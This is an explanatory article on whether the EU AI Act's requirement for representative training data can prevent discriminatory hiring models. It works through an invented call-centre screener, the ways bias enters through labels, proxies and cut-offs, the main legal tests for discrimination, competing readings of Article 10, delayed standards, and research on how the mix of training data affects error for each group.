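# Can Requirements for Representative Training Data Prevent Discriminatory Hiring Models?

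## How is a hiring model built, and when does it discriminate?

A hiring model is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Employers use such software partly because they receive so many applications. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025). Some hiring software places job advertisements, and some estimates what salary a candidate will accept. Employers use screening software between these two stages, to narrow a large pool to the applicants they will consider closely.

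Lawmakers and researchers worry that hiring models treat some groups of applicants worse than others. As one remedy, Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires, among other things, that the data used to build a hiring model be sufficiently representative of the people it will be used to assess. Whether this can prevent discrimination depends on which stage of building the model introduces it, and on what "discrimination" means, since lawyers and psychologists use the word for at least three different things.

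### Building a résumé screener

Marlow, an invented company that runs telephone support centres, receives 5,000 job applications a year and wants software to pick out the ones worth an interview. Its developers give a learning algorithm a set of past cases and let it find a formula, instead of writing rules for spotting a good agent themselves.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms in a project like this, which people tend to confuse. The trainer searches past cases for the formula that best predicts some outcome. The screener is that formula, which takes an applicant's details and produces a score. Because the screener follows mechanically from what the developers gave the trainer, Kleinberg and colleagues look for discrimination in the developers' choices.

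The developers begin by collecting past records, called the training data, in a spreadsheet with one row for each past applicant. Marlow has 10,000 rows, and 8,000 of them describe men, although half of today's applicants are women. How much harm this does depends on whether the same facts predict the same performance for both sexes. Suppose a year out of work predicts weaker performance among men at Marlow but not among women, many of whom spent the year looking after a child. A model that learns mostly from men will then give women lower scores for a gap that doesn't predict their performance. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, explain that when the link between predictor and outcome differs by group, the model mainly reflects the majority's pattern. They also note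 that such differences are rare in personnel selection, so a sample made up mostly of men need not produce a model that is less accurate for women.

Developers next choose the predictors, which are the pieces of information about an applicant that the model uses, such as a test score or the words of a résumé. Their choice can unintentionally bias the model. In one example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an employer adds published rankings for four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not for two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. Collecting too little information can have the same effect. If the employer records which high school applicants attended but not how they did there, the model cannot identify strong students from poor schools.

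One column in the data, the label, records the outcome that the model learns to predict. It stands in for the target, which is what Marlow actually cares about, something like "will be good at this job". Marlow could use as its label whether a recruiter passed the applicant, the supervisor's rating after a year, the number of calls handled, or the months the person stayed, and each would produce a different screener. If the label is a past recruiter's decision, the model learns to imitate the recruiters, including their prejudices. Kleinberg and colleagues think that predicting a human judgement is perhaps the most important way developers introduce disparities by accident. Supervisors' ratings are also human judgements, and Fabris and colleagues cite research on how stereotypes about competence may lower the ratings of women and Black employees.

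More objective measures only partly avoid this problem. Hours at work can differ between men and women because of their home lives. If Marlow's offices are hostile to women, women there may handle fewer calls as a result, and a model trained on accurate call records would then disadvantage new female applicants. The choice of label also determines which rows are usable, because every past applicant has a recruiter's decision but only those Marlow hired have a rating.

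Training then needs an objective, the quantity that the trainer makes as small or as large as it can. Usually this is the average prediction error over all rows. With Marlow's records,

average error = 0.8 × (average error on men) + 0.2 × (average error on women),

so an improvement for men counts four times as much as the same improvement for women. Go back to the year out of work. Say it lowers later performance by 10 points among men and by 0 among women, and say the model has to apply one weight to everybody. If such gaps are equally common in both groups and the groups are otherwise alike, the weight that minimises squared error is −8, which is nearly right for men and badly wrong for women. Nothing in this objective refers to how many women get through. Developers can add a penalty for group differences, usually at some cost in accuracy.

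Before using the screener, developers test it on records they held back from training. This test catches a formula that only fits quirks of the training data, but not a bad label, because the held-back records use the same label.

Finally, Marlow sets a cut-off score of 70 and interviews everyone who reaches it. The cut-off comes after all the machine learning, but it determines how much a gap in scores leads to a gap in interviews.

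Some newer screeners skip most of these steps. The employer gives a general-purpose language model the résumé and the job description and asks for a score. The model was trained mostly on text unrelated to Marlow's applicants, and the wording of the request largely determines what the score measures, as the label and the objective do in a purpose-built model.

### How a model can infer sex or race

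Marlow's lawyers will probably want the column for sex removed. The developers can easily delete it, but much of the information will remain in proxies, which are other predictors that correlate with a trait such as sex. Fabris and colleagues note that names and spoken languages on a résumé can correlate heavily with a migration background, and the timbre of a voice in a video interview can indicate gender.

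A small calculation shows how a proxy gets its weight. Suppose Marlow's recruiters used to pass 50% of men and 30% of women with equally good résumés, and the developers take those decisions as the label. Suppose also that 40% of the women's résumés mention netball and 2% of the men's do. Out of 1,000 records, 800 from men and 200 from women, that makes 16 men and 80 women who mention it. The recruiters passed 8 of those men and 24 of those women, 32 out of 96, or 33%. Of the 904 people who didn't mention netball they passed 428, or 47%. Netball has no bearing on telephone work, yet the word predicts rejection, so training gives it a negative weight. (The 16 men lose points as well.)

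The word acted as a proxy here because it was linked to gender, and gender was linked to the label. If the recruiters had passed men and women at the same rate, the word would have predicted nothing and received no weight. Deleting the word afterward has a limited effect, because a résumé contains many weaker hints of gender that training can combine. Proxies are also hard to detect in the finished formula. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that when several predictors correlate with one another, the trainer keeps whichever subset predicts best, so a model that omits race may still contain a proxy for it.

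They also argue that withholding race from a model can do harm. Suppose teachers write less favorable recommendation letters for minority students than the students deserve. These students then get better college grades than their letters suggest, but only a model that uses race can adjust its predictions to account for this. Antidiscrimination law often discourages this use of race.

There is also no clear line between a proxy and a real qualification that some groups hold more often than others. Fluency in English correlates with where people grew up, but a support agent who talks to English-speaking customers all day needs it. Whether Marlow may use fluency depends on the job as much as on the data.

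### Three meanings of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A screener with a negative weight on "female" does this. Kleinberg and colleagues write that US law strictly prohibits penalizing women as such, even if convincing statistics show that women leave sooner than men. The same prohibition rules out some obvious fixes. If Marlow added five points to every woman's score, it would also be treating applicants differently by sex. Hickman and colleagues consider methods that use group membership when scoring applicants likely to be illegal in the United States.

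Adverse impact, which lawyers also call disparate impact, is a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, whatever anyone intended. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass. Say 100 men and 100 women apply to Marlow, and the model passes 60 of the men and 43 of the women. Dividing one rate by the other gives the adverse impact ratio:

(43 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 100) = .43 ÷ .60 = .72

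In 1978, four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted a rule of thumb for this ratio in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Marlow's ratio of .72 is below this .80 threshold. The model would have had to pass 48 women to reach it.

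These rates come from Hickman and colleagues' study of 2,501 applicants to a service employer. The employer's own screening passed 60% of the White applicants and 43% of the others. The pooled 43% hides a difference between Black applicants, who passed at 0.77 times the White rate, and Hispanic applicants, who passed at 0.62 times that rate.

The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are too small. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass, the ratio is .67, but passing one more woman raises it to .83. The ratio also depends on the cut-off, even when the model and applicants stay the same. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, pass rates of 60% and 43% correspond to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations between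 the averages. With the same gap, if the cut-off rises until only 10% of men pass, about 4.4% of women will pass, and the ratio falls to .44.

A ratio below .80 is evidence that Marlow broke the law, but it isn't conclusive, and Marlow can rebut it. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a claim under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck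 down a diploma requirement and an intelligence test because both disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither was significantly related to job performance.

How much an employer must prove at the second step is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, and that only irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job can create liability. The law firm Seyfarth reported in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) that the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines. They stay in force until a new rule takes effect. The statute itself establishes liability for disparate impact, so no agency can remove it.

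The counterpart in European Union law is indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice puts people of one protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. EU equality directives contain no fixed threshold like four-fifths, but the American threshold is still used outside the US. Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020), in *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, examined two US products used in Britain, Pymetrics and HireVue, and found that both vendors checked for bias against the EEOC's standard.

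Psychologists who study selection tests often mean something else again. Predictive bias is systematic over- or underprediction of one group's performance at the same score. To look for it, Marlow would take men and women with equal scores and compare how they later did on the job. It is quite possible to pass this test and fail the four-fifths rule, or the reverse. Imagine two versions of Marlow's screener, neither of which uses sex as a predictor, with later performance measured by calls resolved, on the same scale as the score:

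| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Men passed, out of 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Women passed, out of 100 | 43 | 50 |
| Adverse impact ratio | .72 | 1.00 |
| Later performance of men who scored 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Later performance of women who scored 75 | 75 | 82 |

Version A's pass-rate ratio falls below four-fifths, but its scores predict the same performance for both sexes, at least at 75. Version B has a perfect ratio but underpredicts women's performance by seven points. This could happen if the developers trained version B on the ratings of supervisors who mark women seven points too low, and the women who apply to Marlow are about seven points stronger than the men. The two differences cancel in the pass rates, but each woman's score is still too low. With a cut-off of 70, a woman who would have performed at 75 scores 68 and gets no interview, while a man who would have performed at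 71 gets one. If Marlow had checked version B against the supervisors' ratings instead of the resolved calls, it would have found no predictive bias.

A requirement for representative data concerns whose records are in the rows of Marlow's spreadsheet. It would have led the developers to look for more records of women, and the weight on a year out of work would have changed. It is much less clear how it would have affected the supervisors' ratings or the decisions of the recruiters, who passed 30% of women and 50% of men. The cut-off isn't in the data, so the requirement would not apply to it.

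## What does the law require of training data, and representative of whom?

The AI Act's data requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the requirements would apply to Marlow's screener if the company used it on applicants in the EU. The provider is responsible for meeting them, and the provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. Marlow is the provider here because it built its own screener, but if it had bought one, the vendor would be the provider.

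*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) explains that there are exemptions for systems that only carry out narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. A program that converts résumés to a common format might qualify. A program that scores résumés and rejects every applicant below 70 is much harder to describe as doing only such tasks.

### The text of Article 10

The EU amended Article 10 in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text. People who refer to a requirement for representative data usually mean paragraph 3, which covers data for training, validation (tuning the model during development) and testing. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete, in view of the system's purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including,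 where applicable, for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Act doesn't define how representative the data must be, which Deman criticises as a source of legal uncertainty for providers.

Providers may combine several data sets to meet the requirement. Marlow could keep its file of 8,000 men and 2,000 women and add 6,000 records of women from a sister company, which would give it 8,000 of each. But if the sister company's recruiters were stricter than Marlow's, three quarters of the women in the combined file would have faced a stricter standard than any of the men, and a model trained on it could learn that women are worse applicants.

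Paragraph 4 adds that the data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. A vendor that trained a screener on applicants in Dublin and sold it to a call centre in Lisbon would have to consider whether the model treats Portuguese school certificates and career paths the same way as equivalent Irish ones.

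Paragraph 2 lists eight subjects that a provider's data management practices must cover, including design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". To cover the last of these, Marlow's developers would have to state their assumption that their label, a recruiter's decision, measures how good an applicant is. Point (f) requires providers to examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires them to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify.

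These two duties also apply to representative data. Even if Marlow's records matched its applicants perfectly, they would still contain the decisions of recruiters who favoured men over equally good women, and Marlow would have to deal with that bias under (f) and (g).

The Act also has recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own. The recital on data quality, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 67*, applies the requirement to data sets "including the labels" and mentions that bias may be inherent in historical data. It isn't obvious what a representative label is. Marlow's labels accurately represent its recruiters' decisions, and they are free of errors as long as recruiters did reject everyone labelled "rejected". They look wrong only when compared with the target, which is whether each person would have been good at the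 job, and the recital leaves open whether providers must make that comparison.

Some hiring models don't learn from data. If Marlow's managers wrote a rule that rejects anyone with more than a year out of work, the Act wouldn't apply, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Suppose instead that specialists encode what they know about telephone work, such as which earlier jobs build which skills, and the software infers from this how well each applicant fits. Under paragraph 6, the data requirements apply only to the data for testing such a system. Marlow would need sufficiently representative test records and would have to examine them for bias, but Article 10 wouldn't govern what the specialists chose to encode. (Marlow couldn't avoid these requirements by not testing, because Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before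 putting them on the market.) It is less clear how paragraph 6 applies to a screener that sends résumés to a language model trained by another company.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

Marlow needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its screener treats ethnic minorities worse. EU data protection law especially tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Marlow can therefore compare men and women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

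*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, which let providers use sensitive data to correct bias. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that exception with a new Article 4a. The conditions, set out in *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data* (ai-act-law.eu), remain strict. A provider may use sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, may not pass them to others, and must record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

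Deman objects that the deletion rule fits badly with bias monitoring, which is ongoing. Marlow hires every year. If it deletes its records of applicants' ethnicity after correcting this year's model, it will have to ask applicants for this information again before it can check the next one.

Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems, whereas Article 4a also covers companies that use a system built by somebody else. An employer that bought its screener may now collect ethnic data to check it for bias, under the same conditions. The preamble to the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the change on the ground that harmful biases can also result from what these companies do. However, Article 4a does not require them to check.

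Lawyers have disagreed about how much the exception permits. Deman argues that under the old provision, a provider must also find a separate legal basis in data protection law. The preamble of the Omnibus describes the provision as a legal basis in its own right, which answers at least part of her argument. The wording also limits the exception. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a refers to the bias duties in points (f) and (g) but not to the representativeness requirement in paragraph 3. A provider that wanted ethnic data only to check whether its training set was representative would probably have to justify the check as part of a search for bias.

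### Four populations and eight data sets

Whether training data is "representative" depends on which population it is supposed to represent. For hiring, there are at least four possibilities: the people who apply, the people qualified to do the job whether or not they apply, the current staff, and the general population.

There is also a choice between proportional data, in which each group has the same share of the records as of the population, and balanced data, in which every group has the same number of records. At Marlow the two are the same for sex, because half of the applicants are women, but they differ for ethnicity. Suppose that Marlow wants 10,000 records for its screener, and that ethnic minorities make up 30% of its applicants, 20% of the qualified workers within commuting distance, 12% of its staff and 25% of the city's residents.

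| Reference population | Minority share | Proportional data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30% | 3,000 minority, 7,000 majority | 5,000 applicants from each group |
| Qualified workers | 20% | 2,000 minority, 8,000 majority | 5,000 qualified workers from each group |
| Current staff | 12% | 1,200 minority, 8,800 majority | 5,000 employees from each group |
| General population | 25% | 2,500 minority, 7,500 majority | 5,000 residents from each group |

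All eight data sets are different, even the balanced ones, which have the same headcounts but contain different people. If 40% of minority applicants have call-centre experience, and 70% of minority employees had it when they applied, then balanced data will include 2,000 minority people with that experience if drawn from applicants and 3,500 if drawn from employees.

The choice of population also determines how much Marlow has to change its data. Say the existing spreadsheet has 1,200 minority records out of 10,000. To match its applicants without collecting new records, Marlow would have to discard majority records until 4,000 records remained in total, since 1,200 is 30% of 4,000. For balanced data, it would have to cut the total to 2,400. But if it chose its own staff as the reference population, it could leave the spreadsheet unchanged and call it representative.

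Paragraph 3 best supports the reading that training data must represent applicants, since it refers to the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a screener is intended for applicants. Paragraph 4 narrows this group to applicants in the place, and for the kind of work, where the employer will use the screener.

Even so, the applicant pool is an awkward standard because it depends on where Marlow advertises and what people have heard about working there. If minority workers hear that the company treats them badly and some stop applying, their share of applicants might fall from 30% to 15%, and a data set with half as many minority records would then be representative.

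Using qualified workers as the standard would avoid this, but Marlow would have to decide who is qualified before building the software meant to help it decide. If it counted only people with a secondary school certificate, and the certificate turned out not to matter for telephone work, the reference population would exclude people who could do the job.

Current staff have the practical advantage of being the only people with performance ratings. If Marlow trains on those ratings, every row in its data will describe an employee, whatever population Marlow wants to represent. It could give more weight to minority employees until they counted for 30% of the data. But recruiters chose those employees, who may differ a good deal from the minority applicants the recruiters turned away.

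The general population is the hardest reference group to justify. It includes children, pensioners and people with no interest in telephone work, so it is hard to connect with the intended purpose of a screener. Its figures are the easiest to find, though, because census offices publish them.

Balanced data match none of the four populations in this example, so they are not representative in the ordinary sense. A provider might still defend them as having "appropriate statistical properties", because a model needs enough records from a small group to learn anything about it. A file with a smaller share of minority records can contain more of them. For example, a file of 500 records with 30% from minorities matches Marlow's applicants but contains only 150 minority records, while a file of 10,000 with 12% from minorities contains 1,200 but doesn't match. If Marlow used each file to estimate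 the share of minority workers who perform well, and the true share was about half, the margin of error would be roughly 8 percentage points with the small file and 3 with the large one.

Matching one characteristic at a time is not enough either. A data set of 3,000 minority men, 2,000 majority men and 5,000 majority women would be 30% minority and 50% female, like Marlow's applicants, but would contain no minority women. Paragraph 3 refers to "groups of persons" without specifying how finely a provider has to divide them. If 10% of applicants are over 50, and age, sex and ethnicity are unrelated, a proportional data set of 10,000 records will include only 150 for minority women over 50.

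### A duty to count people or a duty to correct bias

Suppose Marlow decides that its data should represent applicants, and collects 3,000 minority and 7,000 majority records. Under a narrow reading of Article 10, Marlow has nearly complied, because the duty concerns only how many people from each group are in the data. A broader reading also requires Marlow to look for bias in the data and reduce it.

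The narrow reading is plausible for paragraph 3 alone, but it can't be right for the whole article, because points (f) and (g) would then have no effect. Van Bekkum describes Article 10 as a duty to evaluate data sets against quality criteria that include an examination for bias and measures to correct it. Deman accepts these duties too. The legal scholars disagree more about whether the provider must examine the system's results as well as its data.

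Meding takes this view furthest in *It's complicated* (2025). He argues that point (g) appears to be inspired by technical research on fairness metrics for algorithmic outputs, and he treats the representativeness of the data as only indirectly linked to fairness. Such a metric might compare how often the model passes members of each group, or how often it wrongly rejects good applicants from each. Marlow couldn't calculate either from its spreadsheet alone and would have to run the screener.

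Deman holds a narrower view, drawing on work by the legal scholars Keketso Kgomosotho and Katerina Yordanova. She sees the Act as product-safety law. It regulates bias, which she treats as a technical property that engineers can measure, and leaves existing equality law to decide whether an outcome is discriminatory. In her account, Article 10 is mainly about input data and cannot solve the problem of proxies, such as the word "netball" on a Marlow résumé, however clean the data are. She also reports Yordanova's criticism that paragraph 3 omits some of the usual dimensions of data quality, such as reliability. This omission is serious for Marlow, because two supervisors might rate the same agent quite differently.

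The wording supports the broad reading more strongly on what a provider must examine than on what it must change. Point (f) covers biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, including indirect discrimination. Nobody can tell whether Marlow's data are likely to have that effect without some idea of the formula and the cut-off, so Meding seems right that the provider has to look at outputs. But paragraph 2 as a whole is about managing data sets, and the measures in point (g) are for the biases found under point (f). If Marlow's data were sound and the disparity came from its decision to set the cut-off at 70, it would be hard to find anything in Article 10 that required a lower one.

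Another difficulty with the broad reading is that the Act does not define bias. Deman, again following Yordanova, points out that psychologists use the word for departures from rational judgement and statisticians for systematic errors, and that these call for different remedies. Two versions of Marlow's screener, compared earlier, show why the definition matters. Only version B, which underpredicted women's performance, is biased in the statistician's sense, but a metric that compares selection rates would flag version A. Point (g) requires the provider to mitigate bias under either definition, but does not settle which version needs mitigation.

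### Missing standards and a later start

The EU intended technical standards to settle many of these questions. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies with a requirement if it conforms to a harmonised standard that covers it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gets this status only after the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law and then has a reference to it published in the Official Journal.

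Writing these standards has taken much longer than planned. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for them in May 2023. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. They would then address comments from that consultation only in the standard's next version.

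By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The two that matter most for Article 10 were still drafts in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. One of them, prEN 18284, covers data sets and will define metrics and a methodology for representativeness, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project description by Germany's standards institute, DIN. It may finally give providers a way to measure whether their data are "sufficiently" representative.

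The other draft, prEN 18283, covers bias management and is closer to the broad reading. According to DIN, its scope includes bias from algorithm design choices as well as from data. It is meant to cover bias that is unwanted by the provider and the user "according to their specification of the AI system". This could let companies decide much of what counts as unwanted. If Marlow's specification mentions only prediction errors, it is not clear that a gap in selection rates would count.

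The draft also deals with labels. James Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for it, outlines it in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline has separate sections on reducing bias in raw data and in annotations, the labels that people attach to data. Next to the section on measures of bias, Davenport added "help welcomed".

Critics doubt that standards bodies should make these decisions. *Standardised bias?*, an article about their role under the Act, questions whether the task is feasible, whether the process is legitimate, and how well it can protect fundamental rights. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how these bodies develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a standard did define representativeness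 for hiring, it would settle in practice whether Marlow should compare its data with its applicants or with another group.

Official guidance hasn't filled the gap. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 June 2026 on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk. Such guidelines could help Marlow find out whether Article 10 applies to it, but classifying a system doesn't settle which population its data should represent. The law firm Cobalt says the Commission is still developing its guidelines on applying the Act.

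The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Its preamble gives the late standards as one reason. Some screeners may avoid the rules for longer, because the Act's grace period exempts systems already on the market unless their design later changes significantly. Article 4a applies earlier, so that providers can lawfully look for bias while they prepare.

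### Rules on data outside the EU

One of the closest American equivalents is in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. When an employer uses a sample to show that a selection test predicts job performance, the sample should, as far as feasible, be representative of the candidates normally available in the relevant labour market and include the races, sexes and ethnic groups found there. That population is similar to the qualified workers in the table, whereas the EU text points to applicants. This provision is about the evidence for a test, however, and matters mainly when an employer has to defend a procedure that has an adverse impact. The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, which would remove the provision.

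Newer American rules on hiring software mostly concern outcomes. New York City, for example, requires a comparison of selection rates. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, was closer to Article 10(2). It required developers of high-risk systems to document how they examined their data sources for suitability and possible bias, and how they mitigated that bias, but it did not require the data to be representative of any particular population.

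China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to try to increase the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, and to take steps to prevent discrimination when they select it. "Diversity" is an even looser standard than "sufficiently representative", since it doesn't refer to the people affected. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a résumé screener that a company built for its own recruiters.

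## Which faults does more representative data correct?

More records from an underrepresented group can correct two faults in a hiring model. The model's estimates for that group may be unreliable because they are based on very few people, or the model may apply patterns to that group that hold only for the majority.

An estimate based on few records can be far off by chance. Suppose half of the former shop workers over 55 who join Marlow become good agents. If the training file includes only 16 of them, the share of good agents among those 16 could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%, so the model might rate older shop workers much too low or much too high. Adding more records of these workers narrows that range.

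*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) illustrates the other fault with the SAT, an American college admissions test. Suppose students in the majority hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while minority students do none of this. A minority student is then probably stronger than a majority student with the same score. A model that applies one formula to everyone will fit the majority and underrate minority students.

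Marlow's 8-point penalty for a year out of work has the same cause. With 8,000 records from each sex, the best single penalty would be 5 points, halfway between what is right for men (10) and for women (0). That would still be too high for women, though less so than before, and further off for men. To get both right, the model would need another predictor, such as the reason for the gap, and enough records of women to learn what it means.

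Companies have reduced errors of this kind in other products. After an audit showed that commercial face analysis software did especially badly on darker-skinned women, three of the audited companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that error rates for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) link the improvement in *Representation Matters* to additional data that companies collected in response to the audit.

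Speech recognition is closer to hiring because models that score video interviews take automatic transcripts as their input, so a garbled transcript can lower an applicant's score for a good answer (*Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, 2025). Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Press coverage in the AI Incident Database gives error rates for a hiring vendor discussed in Sheard's *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, a study of Australian employers. The vendor's transcripts get fewer than 10% of words wrong for English speakers in the US, but 12% to 22% for non-native speakers with accents from other countries. Only 6% of its applicant data came from Australia or New Zealand. These figures don't prove that missing records caused the errors, but adding recordings of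 the affected speakers would be an obvious thing to try. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026), further training on impaired speech cut the error rate from 56% to 16% for the speakers whom an ordinary recogniser transcribed least accurately, although most of the test sentences had also appeared in training.

Companies don't necessarily collect representative data unprompted. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, as developers moved to ever larger datasets. The gap between standard and minority accents shrank significantly on only two of eight test sets. This is perhaps the best argument for a legal requirement, because a developer can add a great deal of data without including the people missing from it.

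### How many records does a small group need?

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how a model's error on one group depends on the data:

error on the group ≈ σ² ÷ mᵖ + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

Here m is the number of records from the group and n is the total number of records. The number σ² measures how much the model depends on the group's own records, and is large when the group has patterns of its own. The exponent p determines how quickly that part of the error falls as m grows. Similarly, τ² and q describe the part that falls with records from anyone, such as the error in learning that clear speech helps every agent. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developers collect.

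Suppose that 5% of Marlow's applicants are over 55, and that for both age groups σ² is 2, τ² is 1, p and q are ½, and δ is 0.10. (These values are invented.) A proportional file of 10,000 has 500 records from older applicants, which gives

error on over-55s = 2 ÷ √500 + 1 ÷ √10,000 + 0.10 = 0.089 + 0.010 + 0.100 = 0.199

error on younger applicants = 2 ÷ √9,500 + 1 ÷ √10,000 + 0.10 = 0.021 + 0.010 + 0.100 = 0.131

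The model is wrong about 20% of older applicants and 13% of younger ones, although the file matches the applicant pool exactly. Changing the mix, with the total still at 10,000, has these effects:

| Records from over-55s | Error, over-55s | Error, younger applicants | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (proportional) | 19.9% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,231 | 16.7% | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| 5,000 (balanced) | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

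The middle row is the mix with the lowest average error. Rolf and colleagues show that a group's best share is its population share times σ², raised to the power 1 ÷ (p + 1), and divided by the sum of the same quantity over all groups. With equal σ², this is

0.05^⅔ ÷ (0.05^⅔ + 0.95^⅔) = 0.136 ÷ 1.102 = 12.3%

Older applicants' share of the training data should therefore be more than twice their share of the applicant pool, even if Marlow cares only about average accuracy. An extra record helps a group with 500 records much more than losing one hurts a group with 9,500. More generally, if groups differ only in size, the mix with the lowest average error gives every group of average size or smaller at least its population share.

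The error also depends on the size of the file. A file of 2,000 records with 100 older applicants has the same 5% share, but the formula gives an error of 32% for older applicants. To reduce that error to 13.8%, as in the balanced file, while keeping their share at 5%, Marlow would need about 67,000 records.

It is uncertain how well the formula describes a real screener. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and census incomes. The exponent p was about ½ for the photographs and between 0.02 and 0.21 for the rest. Having ten times as many records from a group removes 68% of the part of the group's error that depends on how many there are if p is ½, and 37% if p is 0.2.

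The best mix is also hard to work out in advance. Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to estimate which mix would minimise error on the worse-served group. Over ten trials, the recommended share of one group in a new sample of 40,000 varied from almost nothing to 82%. Average error changed little across a wide middle range of mixes, so a developer can often give a small group a larger share of the data without much loss of accuracy for everyone else.

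### Errors that more records leave in place

In the formula, δ covers everything that data can't fix. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a more useful breakdown, in which a group's error is the sum of three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that comes from which people happened to be in the training data. Bias, in the technical sense used here, is the error that comes from using too simple a type of formula, such as one that must apply the same penalty for a year out of work to everyone. Noise is the error that even the best possible formula would make with the available predictors. For instance, if older applicants leave their early jobs off their résumés, no formula can use those jobs to predict their performance.

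The gap in error between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. Suppose Marlow's error is 10% for men (7 points of noise, 1 of bias and 2 of variance) and 20% for women (9 of noise, 4 of bias and 7 of variance). Variance accounts for five points of the ten-point gap, bias for three and noise for two. Collecting more records of women shrinks the variance, so it could close about half of the gap. Closing the rest would require a more flexible formula to reduce the bias and better predictors to reduce the noise.

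Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data using 32,561 census records. Their model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 without using their sex. They compared the false negative rates for women and men, meaning the share of high earners in each group whom the model wrongly predicted to earn less. The gap between the two rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The larger sets were drawn from the same data, so women's share stayed roughly the same and the gap shrank because of size alone. They estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points.

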